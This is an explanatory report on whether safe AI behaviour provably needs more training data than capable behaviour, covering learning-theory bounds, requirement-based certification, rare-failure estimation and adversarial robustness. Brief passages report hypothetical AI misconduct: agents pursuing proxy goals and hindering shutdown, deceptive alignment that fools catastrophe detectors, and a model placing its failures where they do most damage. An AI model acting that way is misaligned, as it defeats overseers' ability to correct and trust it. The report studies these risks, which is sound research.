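# Does safe behaviour need more training data than capable behaviour?

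## What would it mean for safety to need more data than competence?

People train a machine learning system on examples, then use it on inputs and tasks that were not among them. Its good behaviour has to carry over to these new cases, and competence often carries over better than safety. One possible explanation is that safety is harder to learn, meaning that it takes more examples or a wider range of training tasks. Researchers can test this explanation with experiments and analyse it with learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data a learner needs.

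For example, in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to operate customer-relationship software, which sales teams use to manage their contacts. A typical task was to create an account with a given name and email address. Safe behaviour included telling the user before saving personal information and warning them about an invalid email address before continuing. Given a new kind of instruction, such an agent might fill in and submit the right form without giving the warning.

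The small model learned by imitating a much stronger one, GPT-5.2, which the researchers ran both with and without safety rules in its instructions. On the training tasks, the student copied the two teachers about equally well, with an imitation error of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error rose only to 16.9 for the unsafe teacher but to 25.9 for the safe one. Imitation error measures how far the student's actions depart from the teacher's, not how many of them are unsafe, so getting the form wrong can raise it as well as skipping the warning. Still, something in the safe teacher's behaviour was harder to transfer to new tasks. These results leave open whether more data would have fixed this and, if so, whether the extra need comes from safety itself or from current training methods.

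### Sample complexity, lower bounds and separations

In the standard set-up, a learner receives examples drawn independently from one fixed source, the training distribution, and outputs a rule. People later judge the rule on inputs from the test distribution. The basic theory assumes that the two distributions are the same. A rule generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on the training examples.

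Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, show where such a number comes from. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and outputs any rule that fits all its examples. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a share ε of inputs, fits a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It fits m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits everything is at most |H|e^(−εm). To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

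m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

With a million candidate rules, an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, 1,682 examples are enough.

Proving that a certain amount of data is enough doesn't prove that a learner needs that much. That requires a lower bound, a proof that no learner of a given kind can succeed with less. The textbook's no-free-lunch theorem is one example. It states that for any learner, and any number of examples smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which this learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of producing a rule that errs on at least an eighth of inputs. The proof uses a set of inputs twice as large as the training sample, so the learner sees at most half of the set. If the answers it sees give no information about the others, it can only guess the answers to the inputs it hasn't seen.

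The claim that safety needs more data than competence is a claim of separation, meaning that one learning goal needs much more of some resource than another in the same setting. Establishing it requires proving both that a modest amount of data is enough for competence and that the same amount is not enough for safety. Proving only that a larger amount is enough for safety does not establish a separation, because a better proof might show that less data would also be enough.

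None of these guarantees hold under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it saw in training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector that has only seen cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. Another million photographs of cows in grassy fields would make it better at detecting cows there, but could easily leave it no better at detecting them on sand.

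### What counts as more data

The pasture photographs give the detector more *examples* but not the variety it lacks. For an agent, the natural unit of variety is the distinct *task* or environment. Slutzky and colleagues strictly separate examples from tasks in their theoretical analysis. They assume that the agent has seen unlimited demonstrations of every training task and copies the teacher perfectly on all of them. Any remaining error comes from unseen tasks, so more demonstrations of the old tasks cannot remove it.

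Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count something related, which this report calls requirements. A requirement is one testable aspect of the intended behaviour. It consists of a loss (a way of scoring mistakes), a distribution of situations to score, and a threshold between pass and fail. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to resemble human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to keep the probability of collision below a limit in hazardous situations. Separate thresholds prevent a car from making up for terrible responses to rare hazards by predicting routine driving slightly better, as it could with a single average score.

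The framework therefore has two sample sizes, one for examples and one for requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a formula for both when the task is to check a finished model. Suppose that losses run from 0 to 1, and that a model misses the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements. By their formula, if the model is tested on 120 freshly drawn requirements with 35 examples each, it will pass every test with probability at most 5%. They leave open how many requirements are needed for learning. Nobody has a general theorem for how many training requirements a learner must meet before its success extends to the rest, and near-duplicate requirements raise the count without covering anything new.

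Labels are another resource. An ordinary training example pairs an input with a label that gives the right answer. A camera can collect inputs automatically, but labels usually require human judgement. If safety needed more inputs but no more labels, that would be a much milder finding than "more data" suggests.

Model size and dataset size are different things, although talk of "scale" tends to conflate them. The number of parameters governs which rules a learner can express. In one of the textbook's bounds, for a model with 64-bit parameters, the sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a bigger model calls for more data instead of substituting for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that bounds of this type are often too loose to explain how well modern neural networks generalise, and the formula is a poor guide to what a large network will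 do in practice. But enlarging the model and enlarging the dataset are still different interventions, and if an experimenter does both at once, nobody can tell which one helped.

### Three readings of "inherently"

The strongest version of the claim is that no learning algorithm can be safe with only the amount of data that suffices for competence. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a result this strong for an artificial problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Their proof covers every learning algorithm but only one family of data distributions, so extending it to photographs or office tasks would require a separate argument that they are similar.

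On a weaker reading, the claim applies only to a restricted class of learners. The same researchers studied a second problem whose features take only two values, much like the black and white pixels of a scanned digit. Linear classifiers, which weight the features and add them up, need far more examples to withstand small alterations of the input than to be accurate without them. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of its two values needs no more data than ordinary learning, because the rounding removes the alteration. Someone who had studied only linear classifiers would have wrongly concluded that robustness inherently needs more data on this problem.

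Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a more extreme case. They built a class of rules with a VC dimension of at most 1, which makes ordinary learning easy. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. No "proper" learner, which must output a rule from the class, can learn to be robust on this class, however many examples it gets. An "improper" learner, which may output a rule from outside the class, can do so with finitely many examples.

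The weakest reading is that safety needs more data under present training methods. The office-agent experiment alone supports no stronger reading, because it tested one small model that learned only by imitation. Slutzky and colleagues argue that the cause lies deeper. Their theorem shows that in certain control problems, the best safe behaviour can vary more sharply from task to task than the best behaviour without safety. This holds whatever the training method, but it does not give a lower bound on the number of tasks needed for training.

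The remedy depends on which reading is correct. If the gap comes only from present methods, better ones could close it with the data people already have. If it comes from a class of learners, the remedy is a different kind of model. If it holds for every learner, the remaining options are to collect the extra data or to use knowledge about the problem that the theorem did not assume.

### What the theorems count as safety

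A classifier's standard error is the share of ordinary inputs it gets wrong, P[f(x) ≠ y], where f(x) is the classifier's answer and y is the right one. Its robust error is the share of inputs for which *some* permitted alteration makes it wrong, P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x)], where B(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x. In image experiments, B(x) usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most a small fixed amount. B(x) includes x itself, so the robust error is never below the standard error.

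For agents, which act over time, safety often means keeping some quantity, such as the probability of a collision, under a limit (constraint satisfaction). Slutzky and colleagues distinguish risk avoidance (keeping out of dangerous states) from risk handling (coping with disturbances). One of their test beds is a simulated four-rotor drone. For the drone, avoiding risk means reaching its target without entering certain cubes of airspace, and handling risk means flying well while a force of limited strength pushes it in the worst possible direction.

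Pursuing the intended goal is another distinct property. An agent may learn a proxy goal, which matches the intended one on the training tasks but differs from it elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, observes in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that even a perfectly robust system is dangerous if its objective contradicts human values.

A result about one of these forms need not carry over to another. A drone may learn to avoid the cubes in still air without learning to handle gusts, or the reverse. Slutzky and colleagues prove their theorem only for risk handling; their evidence on risk avoidance is experimental. Image classification is even further removed from an agent's goals, so a proof that robust classification needs more examples is at best suggestive about how many tasks it takes to instil the right goal.

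### Capability and alignment under distribution shift

*2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of work on the report *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposes two axes of robustness, capability and alignment. Each can hold or fail when the situation is new. People usually measure robustness as a single quantity, the drop in performance when conditions change.

Faced with an unfamiliar form, the office agent might press the wrong buttons and get nowhere. That is a failure of capability, and mostly a nuisance. Or it might complete the form smoothly because it learned to pursue a submitted form, whether or not the user is informed. In that case, its capability has carried over to the new situation but its alignment has not. This combination seems more dangerous in general, since the agent can competently pursue the wrong goal and, in the extreme case, hinder people who try to shut it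 down. Training that widens the range of situations in which an agent is competent, without widening the range in which its goal is right, could therefore leave people worse off. The note suggests that total confusion in new situations would be preferable for some systems.

The two axes have no agreed measures, and readers who commented on the note doubted that anyone can fully separate them. An image classifier that is meant to classify pandas accurately but gets one wrong might lack capability or might have the wrong objective. From behaviour alone, one can always redescribe an incompetent agent as perfectly pursuing some peculiar goal. One commenter replied that people normally have more than behaviour to go on, because they can fine-tune the system a little, or reword its instructions, and see whether the failure disappears. That seems right in practice, but it means that an error figure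 alone, such as the 25.9 for the office agent, cannot be used to determine which axis explains the failure.

AISI lists as an open problem the question of when networks that appear aligned in training stop generalising that alignment to novel situations, for instance by reverting to proxy goals. It starts from the premise that training data determine behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from its architecture, optimiser and order of training. If so, the number of examples alone cannot determine whether safe behaviour generalises, because two networks trained on identical data may behave alike throughout training but differently on the first unfamiliar task.

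## Is the extra data only the price of allowing fewer errors?

The simplest argument that safe behaviour needs more data is that people tolerate fewer errors in it. If a competent assistant occasionally fails at a task, its user can try again. In high-stakes use, unsafe behaviour has to be rarer, because one failure may do serious harm and a widely used system has many chances to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the model will produce one harmful output a day on average. Fewer errors generally take more examples, so if safety requires a lower error rate, it also requires more data.

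The finite-class bound from *Understanding Machine Learning* puts numbers on this. With its two terms written apart, it is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a class of 2^100 rules, the most that 100 bits can distinguish, and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3. About 720 examples are then enough for an error rate of 10%, and about 7.2 million are enough for one error in 100,000.

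The same calculation applies to tasks that have nothing to do with safety. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the permitted error ε, so one sample is 10,000 times larger than the other because its tolerance is 10,000 times smaller. A mail-sorting program limited to one error in 100,000 would need the same 7.2 million examples, and a safety rule that may fail one time in ten would need only about 720.

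The bound proves only that 7.2 million examples are enough, but some growth with 1/ε is unavoidable. Suppose that one kind of situation makes up one in 100,000 inputs, and that the right response to it can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A random sample of 10,000 examples has a 90% chance of not including it. For a 95% chance of including it, the sample needs about 300,000 examples, compared with 29 for a situation that makes up one in ten inputs. No algorithm can avoid this, because a sample without the situation doesn't contain the information needed to respond correctly. If every candidate rule is imperfect and the learner only tries to come within ε of the best one, the standard bound grows with 1/ε², and the ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million.

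### Drawing the hazards directly

These calculations assume that the learner trains on examples as they naturally occur, but engineers can also choose the examples. Suppose that a car can do serious harm only in hazardous situations, which make up one situation in 10,000. If the car mishandles 10% of hazards, it makes a harmful error in one situation in 100,000, which is the stricter limit above. So if engineers can stage or simulate hazards, the learner only has to reach 10% error on a distribution of hazards alone, and about 720 hazard examples are enough.

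The saving comes from not having to wait for hazards to turn up. Among 7.2 million ordinary situations, about 720 would be hazards, so the learner sees about the same number of hazards either way. The car must also be competent in ordinary driving, so the learner needs an ordinary sample as well. With about 730 examples of each kind, it has a 95% chance of meeting both limits at once, so safety doubles the amount of data instead of multiplying it by 10,000.

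Targeted sampling avoids the extra data needed because hazards are rare, but a stricter error limit still requires more examples. A car that mishandles one hazard in ten may not be fit for the road. If people want it to mishandle at most one in 1,000, the bound rises from about 720 hazard examples to about 72,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 720 million examples for the same guarantee.

All of this assumes that somebody can produce the hazards. Engineers know many driving hazards in advance, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and can simulate them. But suppose a fifth of real hazards are of kinds the simulator never produces. A car that mishandles 10% of simulated hazards could then mishandle up to 28% of real ones, made up of 8% from the kinds it trained on and 20% from the kinds it didn't. More simulated examples can reduce only the 8%.

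For a general-purpose language model, nobody has anything close to a complete list of hazards. One response is to automate the search for them. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a simple scheme for this. Developers build a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, then adjust the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes as likely as possible while training the model to make them as unlikely as possible. The Center sees two main obstacles. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and random sampling is a very slow way to measure the catastrophe rate when catastrophes are rare. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) also identifies a particularly dangerous case in which such adversarial training might fail, called deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for the sake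 of some other goal. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, includes a related open problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which is the question of whether an AI system contains enough information for people to construct the contexts in which it might behave maliciously. If it does, people could turn unknown hazards into training examples.

### A population of requirements

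Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build something like targeted sampling into a general framework, which they call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ and up to an error of ε. Write ℓ for a requirement's loss, D for its distribution of situations and τ for its threshold. The learner looks for a rule h that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

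P[ E ℓ(h, x) > τ ].

The expectation E is over situations x drawn from D, and the probability P is over requirements (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from a distribution T. The full expression is the probability that h fails a randomly chosen requirement.

Their main example is a car that learns to drive by imitating people. It may copy bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, but averaging the loss over all situations causes a subtler problem. On a wide road, human drivers may keep a little to the left or right, and a model scores better if it predicts this harmless variation more precisely. Suppose the same model gives a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle that human drivers steer around. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its loss each time the obstacle appears. If that happens in one situation in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00007. A tiny improvement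 on wide roads more than offsets this, so the model scores better than a safer one that predicts the harmless variation slightly less well.

Separate thresholds prevent this trade. Designers can also weight hazard avoidance in T as heavily as they like, however rare hazards are on real roads.

The learner gets n requirements, drawn from T, and m examples in total. As it learns, it chooses which requirement each new example comes from. For instance, it could take more examples from requirements it is close to failing. Ordinary learning is the special case with a single requirement.

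### What it costs to check a finished model

Most of the framework's theorems are about checking a model after training, which is a much easier problem than learning. To check whether a fixed rule has an error above ε, an evaluator can test it on ln(1/δ)/ε random examples and reject it at the first mistake. For a limit of one error in 100,000 and 95% confidence, this takes about 300,000 examples, compared with 7.2 million in the learning bound. The ln|H| term isn't needed because the evaluator tests only one rule, which was chosen without using the test examples.

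Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this check to requirements, with the formula behind the earlier figure of 120 requirements and 35 examples each. The model passes only if its average loss stays within the threshold on every requirement drawn. For a stricter check, let the permitted share of badly missed requirements fall from 5% to ε = 0.001, and keep δ = 0.05 and the margin γ = 0.1. The budgets are then

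- examples per requirement: ln 2 / (2γ²), rounded up to 35
- requirements: 2 ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up to 5,992.

That makes 209,720 examples. If the model misses a threshold by more than 0.1, its average over 35 examples reveals the failure at least half the time. A bad model has such failures on more than one requirement in 1,000, so each randomly drawn requirement has at least a one-in-2,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that a bad model passes all 5,992 requirements is therefore at most (1 − 1/2,000)^5,992, which is just under 5%.

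With a margin of γ = 0.1, the evaluator needs less data than would often be necessary in practice. Suppose a requirement limits the probability of collision in some hazardous scene to 1%. Under the certificate, this requirement counts as badly violated only if the probability exceeds 11%. If the margin is tightened to 0.01, the evaluator needs 3,466 examples per requirement instead of 35, and about 21 million in total.

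A good model can also fail the test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that sampling noise may cause a model to fail when its true loss exactly equals the threshold, and the problem gets much worse with thousands of requirements. Under a 1% collision limit, a single collision in 35 trials fails the requirement. If every requirement had this form, a car would have to complete all 209,720 trials without a collision. A car that collides in one trial in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, would have essentially no chance of passing. Developers who use the failures to improve their model also need fresh requirements for the next check, because the guarantee only covers a model they chose before the check.

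Measuring how far a model falls short takes more data than certifying a pass. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the model's loss exceeds each requirement's threshold. Their "misalignment gap" is the average of these squares over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means that the training results overstated how well the model meets requirements in general. Their simplest method estimates the gap to within ε using about 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples for each, and an equal number of examples from the training requirements. With δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples in total for ε = 0.1, and about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples for ε = 0.01.

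The method needs several examples per requirement because random error in the measured loss biases the estimated violation upward. If the model's true loss on a requirement is exactly at the threshold, there is no violation, but random error will often push the measured loss above the threshold, which counts as a violation. Errors that push it below the threshold don't offset this. Averaging over more requirements doesn't help, since each one has the same upward bias. A more efficient method assesses many requirements crudely, with one or two examples each, and then estimates corrections from fewer and fewer requirements with more and more examples each. This reduces the total number of examples from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε².

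Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no evaluator can improve on either budget by more than a constant factor, even by choosing each test based on earlier results. An evaluator who could learn the exact score of every sampled requirement without running any tests would still need on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² requirements in the worst case. Pollsters face the same problem when they try to tell a 50% share of the vote from a 51% share.

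Checking therefore requires a minimum amount of data, which rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. But the theorems apply equally to competence requirements, so verifying safety takes more data than verifying competence only to the extent that people want a smaller ε or γ for safety.

### What it costs to learn from requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a training procedure, proxy-boosting, for the requirements that a learner already has ("proxy" is their word for a requirement). It first gives all n requirements equal weight and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests this model on fresh examples, raises the weights of the requirements on which the model did badly relative to the threshold, and trains another model with the new weights. This repeats for many rounds. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time it has to act.

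This works if some single rule satisfies every requirement with room to spare and ordinary training comes close to the best weighted average in every round. If ρ is the slack left after accounting for training error, then after 32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² rounds the combined system meets every training requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of requirements, n, appears only inside the logarithm, so a longer list adds few rounds. But each round trains a new model, and with 1,000 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives about 32,000 rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The formula also doesn't include the number of examples needed to train the models.

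None of this covers requirements the learner has never met, where one would expect safety to fail. The finite-class argument does extend to them in a simple case. Suppose one of the 2^100 rules satisfies every requirement, and the learner can see exactly which requirements each rule satisfies. The earlier formula then applies with requirements in place of examples, and about 720 training requirements are enough to bring the failure rate on new ones below 10%. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, about 72,000 are enough.

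The same formula is useless for a modern network. A model with a billion 64-bit parameters would need about 440 billion requirements to get below 10%. Real networks presumably need far fewer, and the number will depend on the class of rules, the learning algorithm and how much the requirements have in common. The theorems on checking can't settle the number, because they apply to a given model and don't cover how it was learned.

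All the guarantees are also relative to T, the distribution the designers chose. A certificate at ε = 0.001 permits failure on one requirement in 1,000, and that one may matter more than all the others. A requirement that nobody thought to include has probability zero under T, so a model can violate it completely and still receive a perfect certificate. Nor does the certificate cover situations where the training tasks leave the intended goal ambiguous, unless somebody writes a requirement that resolves the ambiguity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements and look for missing ones by examining the failures of candidate models. They also warn that the generator and the learner might share blind spots. That seems a serious worry if both come from similar training data, because the tests would then tend to miss the same requirements that the model fails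 to meet.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even when developers know exactly which distribution of inputs matters, the failures may be too rare for them to observe. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model's output is to have some yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. With n random samples, an event with a probability far below 1/n will usually not occur, so the natural estimate is zero.

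Wu and Hilton tested methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The rare event was one particular token (a word or piece of a word) being the model's top prediction for what comes next. They ran each model on more than four billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods being tested could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, random sampling has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion event.

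The best methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely, sampled those more often, and then weighted each result down to reflect how rarely such inputs occur. This is similar to drawing hazards directly, but for measurement, and it has a similar weakness because the search has to find some bad inputs first. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens these searches often found no such inputs and gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the model is safe.

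Parulekar and Liu's own method works on the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. It divides the path to the rare event into stages, estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplies the results. Five stages with a chance of one in ten each would give one in 100,000. The method's estimates were less biased than those of an older activation-based method, which tended to be too high. But that tendency made the older method score better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. That scoring may well be more appropriate for a safety check.

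Some estimates of rare behaviour are feasible for larger models. Angell and colleagues estimated how often safety-trained chat models respond harmfully to a given query, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't yet done so, and found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover new kinds of hazard.

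A more ambitious idea is to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse, equals one specific value. No search will find such an input. But hash values are spread almost evenly, so anyone who understands how the model works can estimate the probability as one divided by the number of possible values.

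The Alignment Research Center gives another example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the joint probability by random sampling would take around 10^18 samples. Someone who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples in total.

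In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show that this can work for at least one kind of neural network. Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and correlations, and calculates from the weights how that description changes at each layer, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. The researchers suggest that training networks on such estimates could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophic failures. If that worked for real systems, a stricter tolerance would no longer require proportionally more data. But apart from a simple demonstration in which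 one network learned to copy another, the networks in these experiments were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were Gaussian noise, so they were very different from a trained language model.

All of these calculations assume that failures happen by accident at a fixed rate. UK AISI objects that the worst case for safety is a sufficiently advanced model that controls which cases make up the permitted share ε. Such a model could behave perfectly in routine cases and fail only on the few occasions when failure does the most damage. Averaging over many outputs, so that no single response is decisive, would help in some uses, but not in high-stakes settings where one dishonest output is enough to cause harm. An attacker who picks the inputs can also concentrate failures in the most damaging cases, and for that situation there are lower bounds on the training data needed that don't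 depend on a stricter tolerance.

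## When does robust classification provably need more examples than accurate classification?

Schmidt and colleagues proved the best-known lower bound of this kind, for data drawn from Gaussian distributions. There, one example is enough to classify ordinary inputs with 1% error, but if an adversary can alter the inputs slightly, a learner with too few examples does barely better than chance.

### Two clouds and an adversary

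An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. The two classes depend on a hidden centre θ, which is also a list of d numbers. To produce an example, one tosses a fair coin for the label y, which is +1 or −1, takes the point yθ, and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate:

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I).

One class therefore forms a cloud around θ and the other forms a cloud around −θ. The vector θ has length about √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise can be much larger because, under the theorem, σ can grow in proportion to d^(1/4). The learner sees n labelled examples but not θ. At test time, an adversary can shift each coordinate of an input by up to ε, in whichever direction does the most harm.

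With high probability, one example is enough for a standard error of 1%. A robust error of 1% takes more. For ε up to 1/4, order ε²√d examples are enough. With fewer than order ε²√d / log d, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 50%. That is about as bad as a rule that gives the same answer to every input, which has a robust error of 50% because it is right about one of the two classes and no alteration can change its answer.

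One example is enough for ordinary accuracy because the learner can add up weak evidence from many coordinates. Multiplying the example by its label gives w = yx, a noisy copy of θ, and the learner can classify a new input by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the correct part contributes about d to the sum, while the noise largely cancels and contributes only about σ²√d. The correct part is larger as long as σ² is small compared with √d. A NeurIPS reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues' paper pointed out that this also relies on the symmetry of the problem, since an example of one class shows where the other class lies.

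### Why no learner can escape the bound

The proof starts by making θ itself random, with each coordinate an independent standard Gaussian. Bayes' rule then gives everything that anyone could infer from the examples. Let z̄ be the average of the n examples, each multiplied by its label. Given the data, θ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean

m = n z̄ / (σ² + n)

and variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate. So as far as the data can tell, a new positive example comes from a cloud around m, and a new negative one from a cloud of the same shape around −m.

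Suppose the adversary subtracts m from every positive example and adds m to every negative one, which is allowed if no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so an altered input gives no information about its class. If the classifier labels a share p of these inputs positive, it gets p of the negatives and 1 − p of the positives wrong, so its average error across the two classes is one half for any p.

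The expected robust error is therefore at least half the probability that m is small enough for this attack. Averaged over all possible centres and samples, each coordinate of m is Gaussian with variance n/(σ² + n), which gives

expected robust error ≥ ½ P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · max |vᵢ| ≤ ε ],

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard Gaussians.

This argument holds for any classifier, whether a weighted sum or a deep network, and for any learner, even one with unlimited computing power. The adversary doesn't need to inspect the classifier, because it can calculate m from the training data alone and apply the same shift to every member of a class.

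The formula also explains the order √d / log d. The largest of d standard Gaussians is usually about √(2 ln d) in size, so when n is small compared with σ², the attack tends to work as long as n is below about ε²σ²/(2 ln d). For fixed ε, this threshold is of order √d / log d because σ² is proportional to √d.

The bound is an average over possible centres θ, so every learner must do at least this badly for some θ, though not necessarily for every θ. For example, a learner built around the true centre would need no data.

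### A worked example

Suppose d = 10^8, σ = 50 and ε = 0.5, and a learner with one example uses w = yx as its weights. On a new input, the weighted sum is on the correct side of zero by 10^8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 × 10^7. The learner misclassifies the input only if noise shifts the sum more than four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens for about 0.003% of inputs.

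The adversary shifts each coordinate by only a hundredth of the noise, but it shifts all hundred million in the harmful direction. This moves the sum by about 2 × 10^9, or 20 times the average advantage, so the same classifier gets practically every altered input wrong.

Even with 17 examples, the best possible learner has an expected robust error of at least 44.5%. For n = 17, the factor √(n/(σ² + n)) is 0.0822, so the attack in the proof works unless at least one of 10^8 standard Gaussians exceeds 6.08. The probability that none does is 89%, which gives the 44.5% bound.

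The guarantee weakens quickly after that, and at 20 examples it is only about 7%. It is this weak because the proof counts only attacks that completely erase the difference between the classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives the exact minimum robust error for every number of examples. In this case, the best possible learner has a robust error of nearly 50% with 17 examples and about 43% with 50. It needs about 112 examples to reach 1%.

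The best robust rule explains this slow progress. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) shows that this rule starts from the best estimate of the centre and moves every coordinate towards zero by ε. Any coordinate smaller than ε gets a weight of zero, because the adversary could cancel it. With 17 examples, the estimated coordinates are typically about 0.08 in size, so almost all of them become zero when ε is 0.5. With 112 examples, about 1.6% stay nonzero, which is enough. If the learner knew θ itself, 62% would stay nonzero and the robust error would be practically zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the learner lacks only the data to find it. Later work showed that unlabelled inputs can make up much of the shortfall.

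The example uses a hundred million coordinates because the gap grows slowly with d. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 3,072. With that many coordinates, ε = 0.5, and just enough noise for one example to give a standard error of 1%, the exact minimum for a robust error of 1% is about nine examples. The published constants give a much looser bound. With σ = d^(1/4)/32 and ε = 1/4, as in the upper bound, the simplified lower bound exceeds one example only when d passes ten trillion. The theorem proves that the gap exists and grows without limit, but it isn't a good guide to how many photographs a robust classifier needs.

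### A second problem, where rounding removes the gap

The Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues is just as easy for ordinary learning but behaves quite differently under attack. Every coordinate of the hidden centre θ and of the examples is now +1 or −1. Each coordinate of an example matches that of yθ with probability ½ + τ, independently of the others.

With d = 10^8, their guarantee of 1% standard error from one example holds for τ = 0.0123. Each coordinate then matches only 51.2% of the time, so the evidence is again very weak in each coordinate and spread over a huge number of them.

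A linear classifier is fragile here for the same reason as before. Even with the best possible weights, the average advantage of the right answer is 2τ times the total size of the weights, and the adversary can remove ε times that total. Once ε exceeds 3τ (0.037 in this example), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, no matter how much data it is trained on. For smaller ε, more data helps, but a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples to get the robust error clearly below 50%. When ε is comparable to τ, and τ is of order d^(−1/4), this is again about √d / log d. With fewer examples, the learner can do little better than guess the sign of any single coordinate of θ, so its weights are too uncertain to withstand the adversary.

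Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 before taking the weighted sum removes the need for extra examples for any ε below 1, about 27 times the limit for linear classifiers. The adversary can turn a +1 into 0.4 but not into a negative number, so rounding restores the original value. A classifier trained on one example therefore still has an error of at most 1% under attack.

No such repair is available in the Gaussian model, because a shifted input is still a plausible input, and once the classes coincide, no processing can separate them. In the Bernoulli model, the alteration is detectable because ordinary inputs cannot take a value like 0.4.

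The two problems need about the same number of examples for ordinary learning, but for robust learning the numbers differ by a factor of order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. So we can't infer how much data robustness needs from how much accuracy needs. And if one kind of model needs more examples for robustness than for accuracy, a different representation of the same data may remove that gap.

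To use rounding, the designer had to know that inputs take only two values, and that knowledge replaced thousands of examples. One reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues' paper found the result a bit trivial because rounding simply undoes the attack, which is fair as a comment on the mathematics. But for natural data, nobody knows what the equivalent of rounding would be.

### The image experiments of 2018

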